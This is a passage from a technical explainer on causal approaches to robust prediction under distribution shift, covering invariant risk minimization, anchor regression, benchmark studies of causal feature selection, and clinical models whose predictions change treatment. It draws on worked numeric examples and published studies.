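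The method needs enough environments that differ in the right ways. Suppose the training data come from two hospitals, one with $a = 1$ and the other with $a = 0.5$. The best weight for predicting $Y$ from $Z$ alone is

$$\frac{2a}{2a^2+1}$$

which is exactly 2/3 at both hospitals. Predicting from the marker alone therefore satisfies the invariance condition, and its total error over the two hospitals is 2, the same as for $X$ alone. Nothing in the objective favors the causal predictor. At a hospital with $a = -1$, the marker predictor has an error of 6. Data from a third hospital with any other value of $a$ would have exposed the problem.

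Invariant causal prediction would have rejected $Z$ with just the two hospitals, because it also compares the size of the errors, which are 0.67 at one and 1.33 at the other. However, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this stricter test also rejects the true causes if the outcome is noisier at one hospital.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proves that, for linear problems, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. It does not prove a similar result for nonlinear problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of the method can miss the invariant relation even on very simple problems, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training.

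Anchor regression aims for protection against shifts of limited size. *Anchor regression* (2018) uses a variable that comes from outside the system, such as the time period or the experimental batch, to divide the data into groups. Let $r$ be the error on one case and $\bar r$ the average error in its group. The method minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - \bar r)^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\bar r^2\right]$$

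Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary regression. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on differences between groups, which protects against larger shifts of the kind the groups already show. A developer can therefore choose $\gamma$ to balance average performance against stability under extreme shifts.

According to *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018), the anchor must have no parents in the causal graph. The choice of hospital would not qualify if doctors send the sickest patients to a particular one. Anchor regression also uses only differences in averages. In the blood marker example, all the averages are zero whatever the value of $a$, so anchor regression would give the same model as ordinary regression on the pooled data. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) describes an extension called DRIG that also uses differences in noise. DRIG recovers the causal weights as its protection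 grows without limit, provided that the environments disturb the features in enough directions and do not change the outcome's mechanism.

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* instead requires the developer to draw the causal graph and label the mechanisms that may change as unstable. The method then removes the unstable paths, so it in effect predicts as if someone had set the unstable variables by intervention. It needs no data from the new hospital. In the example, if the developer labels the marker's mechanism as unstable, only $X$ is left.

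This approach can keep some effects of the outcome. Suppose a second marker, $W$, equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1 at every hospital. A model that uses $X$ and $W$ has an error of 0.5 whatever happens to $Z$, half the error of the purely causal predictor. For sepsis, a developer could similarly keep the signs of organ failure and remove antibiotic orders, which depend on local habits. This seems more sensible for diagnosis than using only causes.

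The method's weak point is its reliance on the graph, because it offers no protection if a mechanism that the developer thought was stable changes. There may also be several stable sets of features, such as $X$ alone and $X$ with $W$. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) notes that earlier graph-based methods did not study which set to choose, and proposes choosing the set with the lowest worst-case error.

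### Does robustness require a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any system that performs well under a wide enough range of distributional shifts must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained it.

The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision, such as a prediction, and receives a payoff. The shifts include every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it, as well as random mixtures of these. The agent knows which shift has occurred. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the payoff by changing the environment, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

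For almost all tasks of this kind, someone who knows the agent's best decision under every shift can reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When the agent falls only slightly short of optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall.

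A simple case shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent bets on a yes-or-no outcome, and under some intervention the chance of "yes" is 0.8, which the observer does not know. The observer mixes in a second intervention that forces the answer "no" with probability $p$. A good agent will switch its bet to "no" when

$$(1-p) \times 0.8 = 0.5$$

which happens at $p = 0.375$. From the switching point, the observer can work back to 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

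The theorem does not show that a predictor should use only causal features. An agent that understands the blood marker and knows that $a$ has become −1 will predict $(X-Z)/2$, with an error of 0.5, while the predictor that ignores the marker has an error of 1. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under known shifts. Their result is a reason to learn how the marker works rather than to drop it.

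The theorem also gives a hospital little information about any particular model. A sepsis model may need to be robust to only a few kinds of shift, and Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge. The theorem does not imply that training will produce a causal model, either. Usually, no amount of data on two variables from a single environment is enough to establish which one causes the other.

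The causal model that the theorem guarantees may not be readable. The agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but extracting it requires observing those decisions under a great many interventions. Richens and Everitt hope that researchers will find efficient ways to do this.

Finally, the assumption about decisions excludes treatment, because a treatment affects the patient's outcome. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this extension.

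### Why a readable coefficient is not a causal effect

People who read a regression or a scoring system can easily mistake each weight for the effect of changing that feature. In the blood marker example, the model trained at $a = 1$ gives $X$ and $Z$ weights of 0.5 each, which are the right weights for prediction. But raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1, not 0.5, and raising $Z$ doesn't change $Y$.

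Epidemiologists call a version of this mistake the Table 2 fallacy. The first table in a medical paper often describes the participants, and the second lists the adjusted associations from one regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains why readers should not interpret all the numbers in the second table in the same way.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both infection and stroke, so the researchers include them in the regression. If there are no other confounders, the coefficient for HIV represents its total effect at a given age and level of smoking. The coefficient for smoking represents only part of smoking's effect, because holding HIV status fixed excludes any effect smoking has by making infection more likely.

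Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking adds 3 percentage points to the risk of stroke directly. It also makes HIV infection 10 points more likely, and infection adds 20 points to the risk of stroke. The total effect of smoking is then

$$3 + 0.10 \times 20 = 5 \text{ points}$$

but the regression gives 3. Someone who used that figure to estimate the benefit of preventing smoking would underestimate it.

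Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable that affects smoking and stroke but not HIV. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route by which the new variable could distort it. The smoking coefficient is now confounded, and the age coefficient is biased too. Age and the unmeasured variable both influence smoking, so among people who smoke equally, the two become correlated even if they are unrelated in the population. The age coefficient then includes some of the unmeasured variable's effect. A single regression can therefore contain one valid effect and two misleading ones, and readers cannot tell which is which from the fitted model alone.

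The learning algorithm can also add errors. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. Random forests assigned a substantial part of the effect to the irrelevant feature. Penalized linear regression and boosted trees did so to a lesser degree, while neural networks without added regularization were nearly unbiased. A readable linear model can therefore estimate effects less accurately than a black box trained on the same features.

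This matters to anyone who edits a model by hand. An expert who knows that $X$ has an effect of 1 might see its weight of 0.5 and raise it to 1. If they left the weight on $Z$ alone, the error at hospitals like the training one would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. To get the causal predictor, they would also have to set the weight on $Z$ to 0 and accept an error of 1 at those hospitals.

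## Do models built on causal features hold up better in new settings?

A predictor that uses all the direct causes of an outcome has the best possible worst-case performance, provided that developers can identify those causes and that new settings differ from old ones only in the ways the theorem allows. Nastl and Hardt tested whether this result helps with the data developers usually have. They compared models that used every feature with models that used only causal ones on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets for studying distribution shift.

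Each dataset covers several domains, such as regions or schools. Nastl and Hardt trained every model on some domains, then tested it on new cases from those domains and on cases from a domain left out of training.

### Sorting features by cause

To decide which features were causal, the researchers consulted published studies and government sources, and asked a medical practitioner about the intensive care data. They used three labels:

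- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly influences the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** this larger set contains every causal feature, plus those where influence may run both ways or is plausible but uncertain.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly influences the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

In the diabetes task, a model predicts from survey answers whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes. Nastl and Hardt labeled sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They labeled obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking as only arguably causal. These also affect diabetes risk, but people often change their habits after a diagnosis, and insulin can cause weight gain. They labeled high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke as anti-causal because diabetes makes them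 more likely. They also labeled health insurance as anti-causal, since the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to buy it.

| Task | Domains differ in | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

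The strict causal sets can be very small. For death in hospital, the set contains only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, and no model could predict much about intensive care patients from those. The arguably causal set is a fairer test of the causal approach because it includes the vital signs that doctors check routinely.

### What the restriction cost

The models included boosted trees, several neural networks designed for tabular data, and methods built for distribution shift. Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings for each and trained about 42,000 models for the main results. On all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the best accuracy in both the familiar and the new domains, within the margin of error. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the strict causal set on every task. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more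 common outcome for everyone.

On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in the new setting when models used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. The causal features had a clear advantage on one task, predicting death in hospital, but there the model predicted the majority outcome for every patient. Such a model has little accuracy to lose because it ignores differences between patients. A small drop is therefore weak evidence of safety on its own, even for a cautious hospital that would accept lower accuracy in exchange for it.

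*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used the same feature labels on eight of the datasets. The table gives average accuracy in new domains. Group DRO is a training method that focuses on the group with the highest error, and VREx penalizes differences in error between domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
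|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With boosted trees, the strict causal set scored about 7 percentage points lower than all the features in new domains, while the arguably causal set scored only 0.3 points lower. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal set did slightly better than all the features. These are averages over five random settings without tuning, so differences of half a point may be noise. They still suggest that Nastl and Hardt's result is much stronger evidence against using the strict causal set than against leaving out the features that are plainly not causes.

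Five tasks had anti-causal features. On all five, a model using only these features did no better in familiar domains than always predicting the more common outcome, and on two it did extremely badly in the new domain. However, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks. A feature that predicts poorly alone can therefore still help when other features provide context for it.

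Methods that search for stable relations during training did not help either. Nastl and Hardt tried five of them, including invariant risk minimization, on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. None did better than an ordinary model with the arguably causal features, and several often performed about as well as models with the strict causal set. These methods may find causal relations and therefore lose accuracy as the causal models did, or they may simply predict poorly.

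### Why did the other features help?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the experiments did not meet the conditions of the theory. They examined how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains in three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and all-feature models. Some of the largest changes involved features that Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal. Place of birth and race shifted strongly in the income task, as did age, cognitive difficulty and vision difficulty in a task about public health insurance. Many non-causal features barely shifted.

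Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables confounded the relations. Either would explain the result, since a model with more features has more chances to include stable ones. They illustrate this with simulated data:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ contains the non-causal ones, and $s$ is 1 during training. The model with all the features predicts better if $s$ stays at 1, but the causal model predicts better if $s$ changes to −1.

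The shifting features also have a third explanation. In theory, stability holds only given all the direct causes together, so one cause's relation to the outcome can change when another cause becomes more common. For example, place of birth may predict income differently in New England because education levels there are different, even if both features are true causes and no causes are hidden. A shift in one feature is therefore weak evidence that its causal label is wrong.

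Reddy and colleagues favor hidden confounding. Let $U$ be an unrecorded variable that influences both the features and the outcome. Then

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, U=u)\,P(U=u \mid X)$$

A feature's effect on the outcome can be the same everywhere while other causes of the outcome vary from place to place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 20% where the air is clean and from 30% to 40% where it is polluted, and that the data do not record air quality. If half the smokers in the training region breathe polluted air, a model will predict a 30% risk for smokers. In a region where 90% of smokers breathe polluted air, their true risk is 38%, even though smoking still adds 10 percentage points.

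Now suppose the data include rent, which is lower where the air is polluted. Rent does not cause the disease, but if it indicates air quality, a model that uses it can predict the correct risk, 20% or 40%, for each smoker in both regions. A non-causal feature can therefore make a model more stable. This depends on rent indicating air quality in the new region too, which it would not do in a city where polluted neighborhoods are expensive.

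The evidence that hidden confounding explains these datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the distributions of features and outcomes varied between domains, found variation of every kind, and took this as a sign of hidden confounders. But eligibility rules for a benefit that differ between domains would also change the relation between features and outcome. Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known. Their estimates are between 1.9 and 2.1 on seven of the eight datasets, but this quantity can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates can't be right as absolute amounts.

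The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict causal theory, only the idea that typical tabular data satisfy its assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions failed, and their example of causal features winning uses simulated data rather than a real task. They also object that nobody checked whether the supposedly causal features were stable before using them. But a developer who removes every feature that turns out to shift is selecting for stability, which does not require causal knowledge. The case for causal labels depends on their identifying the stable features *before* the developer sees the new setting, and they did not do so reliably on these 16 tasks.

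### Do the benchmarks contain the dangerous shifts?

If a new domain differs from the old one only in its mix of people, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both, then the best prediction rule that uses all the features is the same in both. Nastl and Hardt suggest that many tabular tasks come close to meeting this condition. In those tasks, a model can do well on the benchmark by learning all the predictive relations it can, whether or not they are causal.

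The sepsis task shows how this can mislead a hospital. Its two domains differ in how long patients stayed in intensive care, so the same hospitals can supply patients to both. When Nastl and Hardt removed the feature that identifies the hospital, accuracy in the new domain fell significantly. They think the feature helps because hospitals serve populations with different risks of sepsis. It would be worthless at best at a hospital that was not in the data, but the benchmark does not test that kind of shift. The X-ray networks described earlier failed in Indiana partly because they had learned to recognize hospitals.

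Shifts can also make a real cause hurt a model's predictions. Nastl and Hardt tested 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. They found subsets that clearly beat the full set on only one task, which was predicting whether students answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. All of those subsets lacked the feature recording which skill was being tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools, and models that used the feature apparently extrapolated badly.

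*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that benchmarks for spurious correlations often disagree, so a method that does well on one may do poorly on another. It proposes measuring how much a spurious correlation makes each task harder, then relying on the benchmark that most resembles the developer's own data. A hospital can apply this advice more simply by testing the model on whole hospitals excluded from training if it plans to move the model between hospitals, and on later years if it plans to keep the model for years.

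Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems that might favor causal methods. One is the pneumonia task, if a model trained on hospital patients had to predict deaths at home. The other uses intensive care records from a hospital that changed its computer system in 2008. Earlier research found that models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate after the change, while models that grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity stayed surprisingly accurate. Grouping helped even though no one removed the effects of illness from the data, so this is better evidence that meaningful features help than that causal ones do.

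### Letting an algorithm choose the features

Experts may label features wrongly, so a developer might prefer to find the causes with a causal discovery algorithm instead. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction and two classic algorithms, PC and FCI, which infer causal graphs from patterns of statistical independence.

The algorithms seldom selected any features as causes. Invariant causal prediction selected some on one of six tasks, PC on four of 14, and FCI on one of 14. Some selections were clearly wrong. Invariant causal prediction classified whether someone had worked last week as a cause of unemployment, and both PC and FCI classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes. A newer algorithm, which ran on a sample of 1,000 records because the full data needed too much memory, selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. No selection did better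 than the arguably causal features.

On four of the six tasks, invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of features, including the true causes if the data contained them. This is evidence that the assumptions fail on these data. However, some datasets were large enough for a statistical test to detect differences too small to matter for prediction, so the rejections do not show how badly the assumptions fail.

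Because researchers know the true graph behind simulated data, they can test separately whether the right features would help prediction and whether an algorithm can find them. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, using 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases each. The right features were the outcome's Markov boundary (its causes, its effects and the effects' other causes). The training and test data came from the same distribution, so the study measured accuracy without any shift.

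Giving a model the true boundary reduced its typical error by a median of 2% to 35%, depending on the model. The table compares this with the results of Grow-Shrink, the most reliable of three algorithms for estimating the boundary. The last two columns show how often a model with the estimated boundary beat the same model with all features.

| Model | Error reduction, true boundary | Wins, 100 features | Wins, 200 features |
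|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% | 35% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 12% | 39% | 37% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 4% | 44% | 78% |

The reduction was 24% for an ordinary neural network, 18% for TabICL, another tabular foundation model, and 2% for the lasso. Models that already ignore most useless features, such as the lasso and boosted trees, gained the least. Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated boundaries rarely beat the full set of features, which is true for TabPFN but too strong for ridge regression and boosted trees at 200 features. The larger problem is that the true boundary helped most with hundreds of features, and none of the three algorithms could handle many more than 200 within the computing budget.

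### Why a missing feature costs more than a useless one

A useless feature hurts because the model has to estimate a weight for it from limited data. For ordinary linear regression with $p$ features, $n$ cases and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Wan and colleagues give the expected squared error, when the features include the whole boundary, as

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

With 1,000 cases, a model that uses 40 boundary features has an error of about $1.04\sigma^2$. Adding 360 useless features raises the error to $1.67\sigma^2$. This increase is substantial, but each useless feature adds little to it, and it shrinks toward zero as the developer collects more cases.

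Omitting a boundary feature also removes information that the other features may not contain, and no amount of data on those features can recover it. In the earlier blood marker example, leaving out the marker doubles the squared error from 0.5 to 1. With 1,000 cases, a developer would have to add nearly 500 useless features to double the error.

Wan and colleagues confirmed the asymmetry by removing features from the true boundary or adding others to it. For every model they tested, a missing feature hurt performance more than an extra one. With TabPFN, a selection had to include roughly 80% of the true boundary before it was likely to beat using all the features. Grow-Shrink found only 59% to 75% of the boundary on average, and the other two algorithms found less than half. Standard scores for causal discovery don't reflect this difference because they count both kinds of error equally.

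Harmful omissions are not always obvious. Leaving out only the other causes of the outcome's effects made predictions noticeably worse, although a doctor might well consider those causes irrelevant to the disease. The results cover only simulated data and numerical outcomes, but the argument about missing information applies more widely. Nastl and Hardt deliberately excluded any feature whose role was in doubt from their strict causal sets, and the same argument helps explain why those sets did so badly.

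### Tests across intensive care units

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical test of a causally motivated method. It used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. The method, anchor regression, penalized differences between the databases rather than selecting features by whether they were causes. The study also developed a version for boosted trees. The models predicted kidney and circulation problems hours or days ahead in databases they had not trained on.

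When the boosted trees predicted creatinine a day ahead, the penalty reduced squared error by around 1% for four of the databases and 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, the least familiar setting. These gains matter more than their size suggests, because for several databases, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the model with the penalty as to match the one without it. But a hospital might not achieve the full gain, because it has to set the strength of the penalty in advance. The usual method for setting it, which leaves out one training database at a time, tended to give a penalty too weak for the least familiar hospitals.

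Local data often helped more than the penalty did. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients predicted creatinine as well as the best model from elsewhere. For five of the larger databases, a model needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients to match one trained on outside data. Between these extremes, refitting the outside model with local data worked best.

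Two other projects report good results, though neither settles the question. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only direct causes and was accurate for patients aged 76 and over after training on younger ones. But splitting patients by age leaves the hospitals and their treatment habits largely the same, so it is an easier test than a new hospital. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new features, without forbidding any. On census data from other states and a later year, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance, but a rule that always predicts the more common outcome can also keep nearly all of its performance. The comparison with a rival method based on correlations is more useful, since that method did worse than the raw features in two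 of the three tests.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when causal knowledge helps a developer who has a few labeled cases from the new setting. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. One group of symptoms looks different in a population with another skin tone, so the developer drops it. Whether the other group has shifted is unknown, so the developer trains one model with it and one without on the plentiful old data, then uses the new cases to choose between them.

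For linear models, the number of new cases needed is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidate models})}{\text{difference in squared error between the best model and the next}}$$

In the blood marker example, choosing between keeping and dropping the marker would take about 20 times more cases if its response had halved than if its scale had reversed. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably do better when the difference is too small for the sample. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when a few local cases are also enough to tell which candidate works.

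### When to drop a non-causal feature

The strongest reason to drop a feature is specific knowledge that its relation to the outcome will end or change. The IBM team knew that the contracts behind some of its predictors of resignation would expire. A hospital that wants early warning of sepsis knows that antibiotic orders come too late to be useful, and a developer who plans to sell a model to new hospitals knows that the old hospitals' identifiers will be meaningless there. None of these decisions requires a full causal graph, and these specific reasons are better grounds for dropping a feature than "it is not a cause."

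Without such knowledge, the decision depends on what the feature contributes and how badly it could fail. Suppose it adds $g$ points of accuracy while its relation to the outcome holds and costs $l$ points if the relation breaks. Dropping it gives better expected accuracy when the probability of a break exceeds

$$\frac{g}{g+l}$$

Suppose a break would lower performance by 5 points. If the features add 0.3 points, as the plainly non-causal ones did for boosted trees in Reddy and colleagues' tests, a 6% chance of a break is enough to justify dropping them. If they add 6.8 points, as the uncertain ones did, the chance would have to exceed 58%. A hospital should drop features at lower probabilities than these if it could not detect a break quickly or if a break would badly harm its patients. A hospital that can collect outcomes for its own patients has less need to drop features, since it can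 check whether their relation to the outcome still holds and refit the model if it doesn't.

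## What happens when predictions change how people are treated?

When a hospital uses predicted risks to decide whom to treat, it changes the outcomes that the model learned to predict, which can change the relation between features and outcome. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that outcome models assume a fixed treatment policy, so a model that was accurate in validation studies can harm patients once doctors use it to change that policy.

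A model trained on past outcomes estimates a patient's risk under the care that similar patients received, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the risk under each available option. These risks can be very different, as they were for pneumonia patients with asthma.

### Why the usual ways of handling treatment fail

Developers usually include past treatment as a feature, train on only treated or only untreated patients, or ignore treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows how each approach can mislead a doctor.

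PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years and includes treatment as a feature. For one woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the estimate is 11% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she does not. This is not a reason for her to stop taking them, since doctors probably prescribed the drugs to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which raise the risk but are not in the model.

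Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose 1,000 people look identical to the model, and the drug lowers everyone's risk by a quarter.

| | People | Share taking the drug | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past high blood pressure | 500 | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| No such history | 500 | 20% | 6% | 4.5% |

Of the 500 people on the drug, 400 have the history, so their average risk is 10.5%. Only 100 of the 500 people off the drug have it, and their average risk is 8%. The drug looks harmful, but the average risk would be 11% if nobody took it and 8.25% if everyone did.

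Training only on untreated patients gives the same misleading 8%. One review covered 58 models for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 of the studies was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

British doctors use QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, to decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for statins that people in the data started while they were being followed, so a person's predicted risk may be low only because similar people in the data began treatment.

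### Why a good forecast can be a poor guide to action

Even a perfect forecast of the outcome may not help much in choosing what to do. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) consider a college that wants more students to return for their second year. In a simplified version of their example, students return only if they have enough time to study and know enough calculus. The college can offer tutoring, or financial aid so that students can work fewer hours.

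Suppose a quarter of a college's 1,600 students lack time, a quarter independently lack calculus, and any student who lacks either will leave. Then 300 lack only time, 300 lack only calculus and 100 lack both. A perfect forecast identifies all 700 who will leave, but doesn't show why. If the college tutors all 700 in calculus, it keeps the 300 who lack only calculus. A calculus test identifies the 400 who lack calculus, and tutoring just those students keeps the same 300. Yet the test is a worse predictor of who will leave, because it misses the 300 who lack only time.

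Liu and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no variables, predicting the outcome is the most useful measurement for choosing an action only when a single action is decisive. They assume that the college knows how time and calculus affect retention. Real colleges know less, so choosing the right measurement is harder for them.

### A harmful model whose AUC improves

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while appearing to work better than before. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for patients who are likely to survive at least six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die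 sooner, so they lose the treatment, but theirs are the tumors that respond to radiotherapy.

Suppose 500 patients have slow tumors and 500 have fast ones. With treatment, 60% of those with slow tumors and 40% of those with fast ones survive. Without it, the figures are 60% and 20%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumors | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors with fast tumors | 200 | 100 |
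| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model can make only two possible predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors to whom it gave the higher chance of survival and the share of people who died to whom it gave the lower chance.

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{300}{500}+\frac{300}{500}\right)=0.60 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{300}{400}+\frac{400}{600}\right)\approx 0.71$$

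The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has made the worse-off group worse still.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. Their proofs cover a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the feature are all yes-or-no variables. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group.

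In this setting, treatment changes for exactly one group. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, the model must be self-fulfilling. Withdrawing treatment cannot raise the outcome's probability in the group where it was already lower, and adding treatment cannot lower it in the group where it was already higher, so the gap between the groups never shrinks. The model is never self-fulfilling if the treatment always makes the outcome less likely.

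The model is harmful exactly when the hospital withdraws treatment from a group that the treatment helped or gives it to a group that it hurts. This does not depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so validating the model at other hospitals does not protect patients from the harm.

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because it helped patients. Suppose nobody takes statins, and the risk of a heart attack is 30% in one group and 10% in another of the same size. A clinic then uses a model to identify the higher-risk group and gives it statins, which halve its risk to 15%. Average risk falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A clinic that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

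| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this table for judging past deployments, not as a way to approve new ones. Their simulations produced harmful, self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and models use many features, so the table may not hold there. The basic warning does not depend on those details, since a single counterexample is enough to show that a rising AUC does not prove safety.

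A calibration check would have revealed the radiotherapy failure, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. It would also have flagged the statin case, where the model predicted a 30% risk and the observed risk was 15%. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterward only if, in every group, the treatment either stays the same or has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

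This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had used the same cancer model to withdraw radiotherapy from patients with slow tumors, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained calibrated, and 500 patients would have avoided the side effects.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues for evaluating predictive systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes. In the cancer example, counting survivors would show the fall from 500 to 400. Other changes at the hospital could also cause such a fall, so a randomized trial would be stronger evidence of the system's effect.

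### Predicting risk under each option

Prediction under intervention means estimating what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Write $Y^a$ for the outcome if the patient follows treatment plan $a$. The quantity to estimate, called the estimand, is

$$P(Y^{a}=1 \mid X=x)$$

"Untreated" can mean several things, so the developer has to choose the treatment plan before building the model. For statins, it could mean taking none for ten years, or taking none now but starting later if cholesterol rises. The first meaning is the natural one for a patient who wants to know what the drug would add. For liver transplants, the useful comparison is between receiving an organ now and never receiving one.

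Three conditions allow a developer to estimate these risks from ordinary records:

- Consistency: people who followed the plan had the outcome that the plan would produce, which requires a well-defined plan.
- Overlap: every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each option.
- No unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same recorded features, nothing else that affects the outcome influenced who received which option.

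If all three hold, the risk under an option equals the observed risk among similar patients who received it:

$$P(Y^{a}=1 \mid X=x) = P(Y=1 \mid A=a, X=x)$$

Here $A$ is the treatment a patient actually received. If one kind of patient always received the same treatment, any prediction for another treatment is pure extrapolation, according to *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The cancer hospital had given every patient radiotherapy, so no analysis of its records could have revealed the 20% survival rate without it. The hospital needed a trial or data from elsewhere. The pneumonia model's developers faced nearly the same problem, because all their patients had been in hospital.

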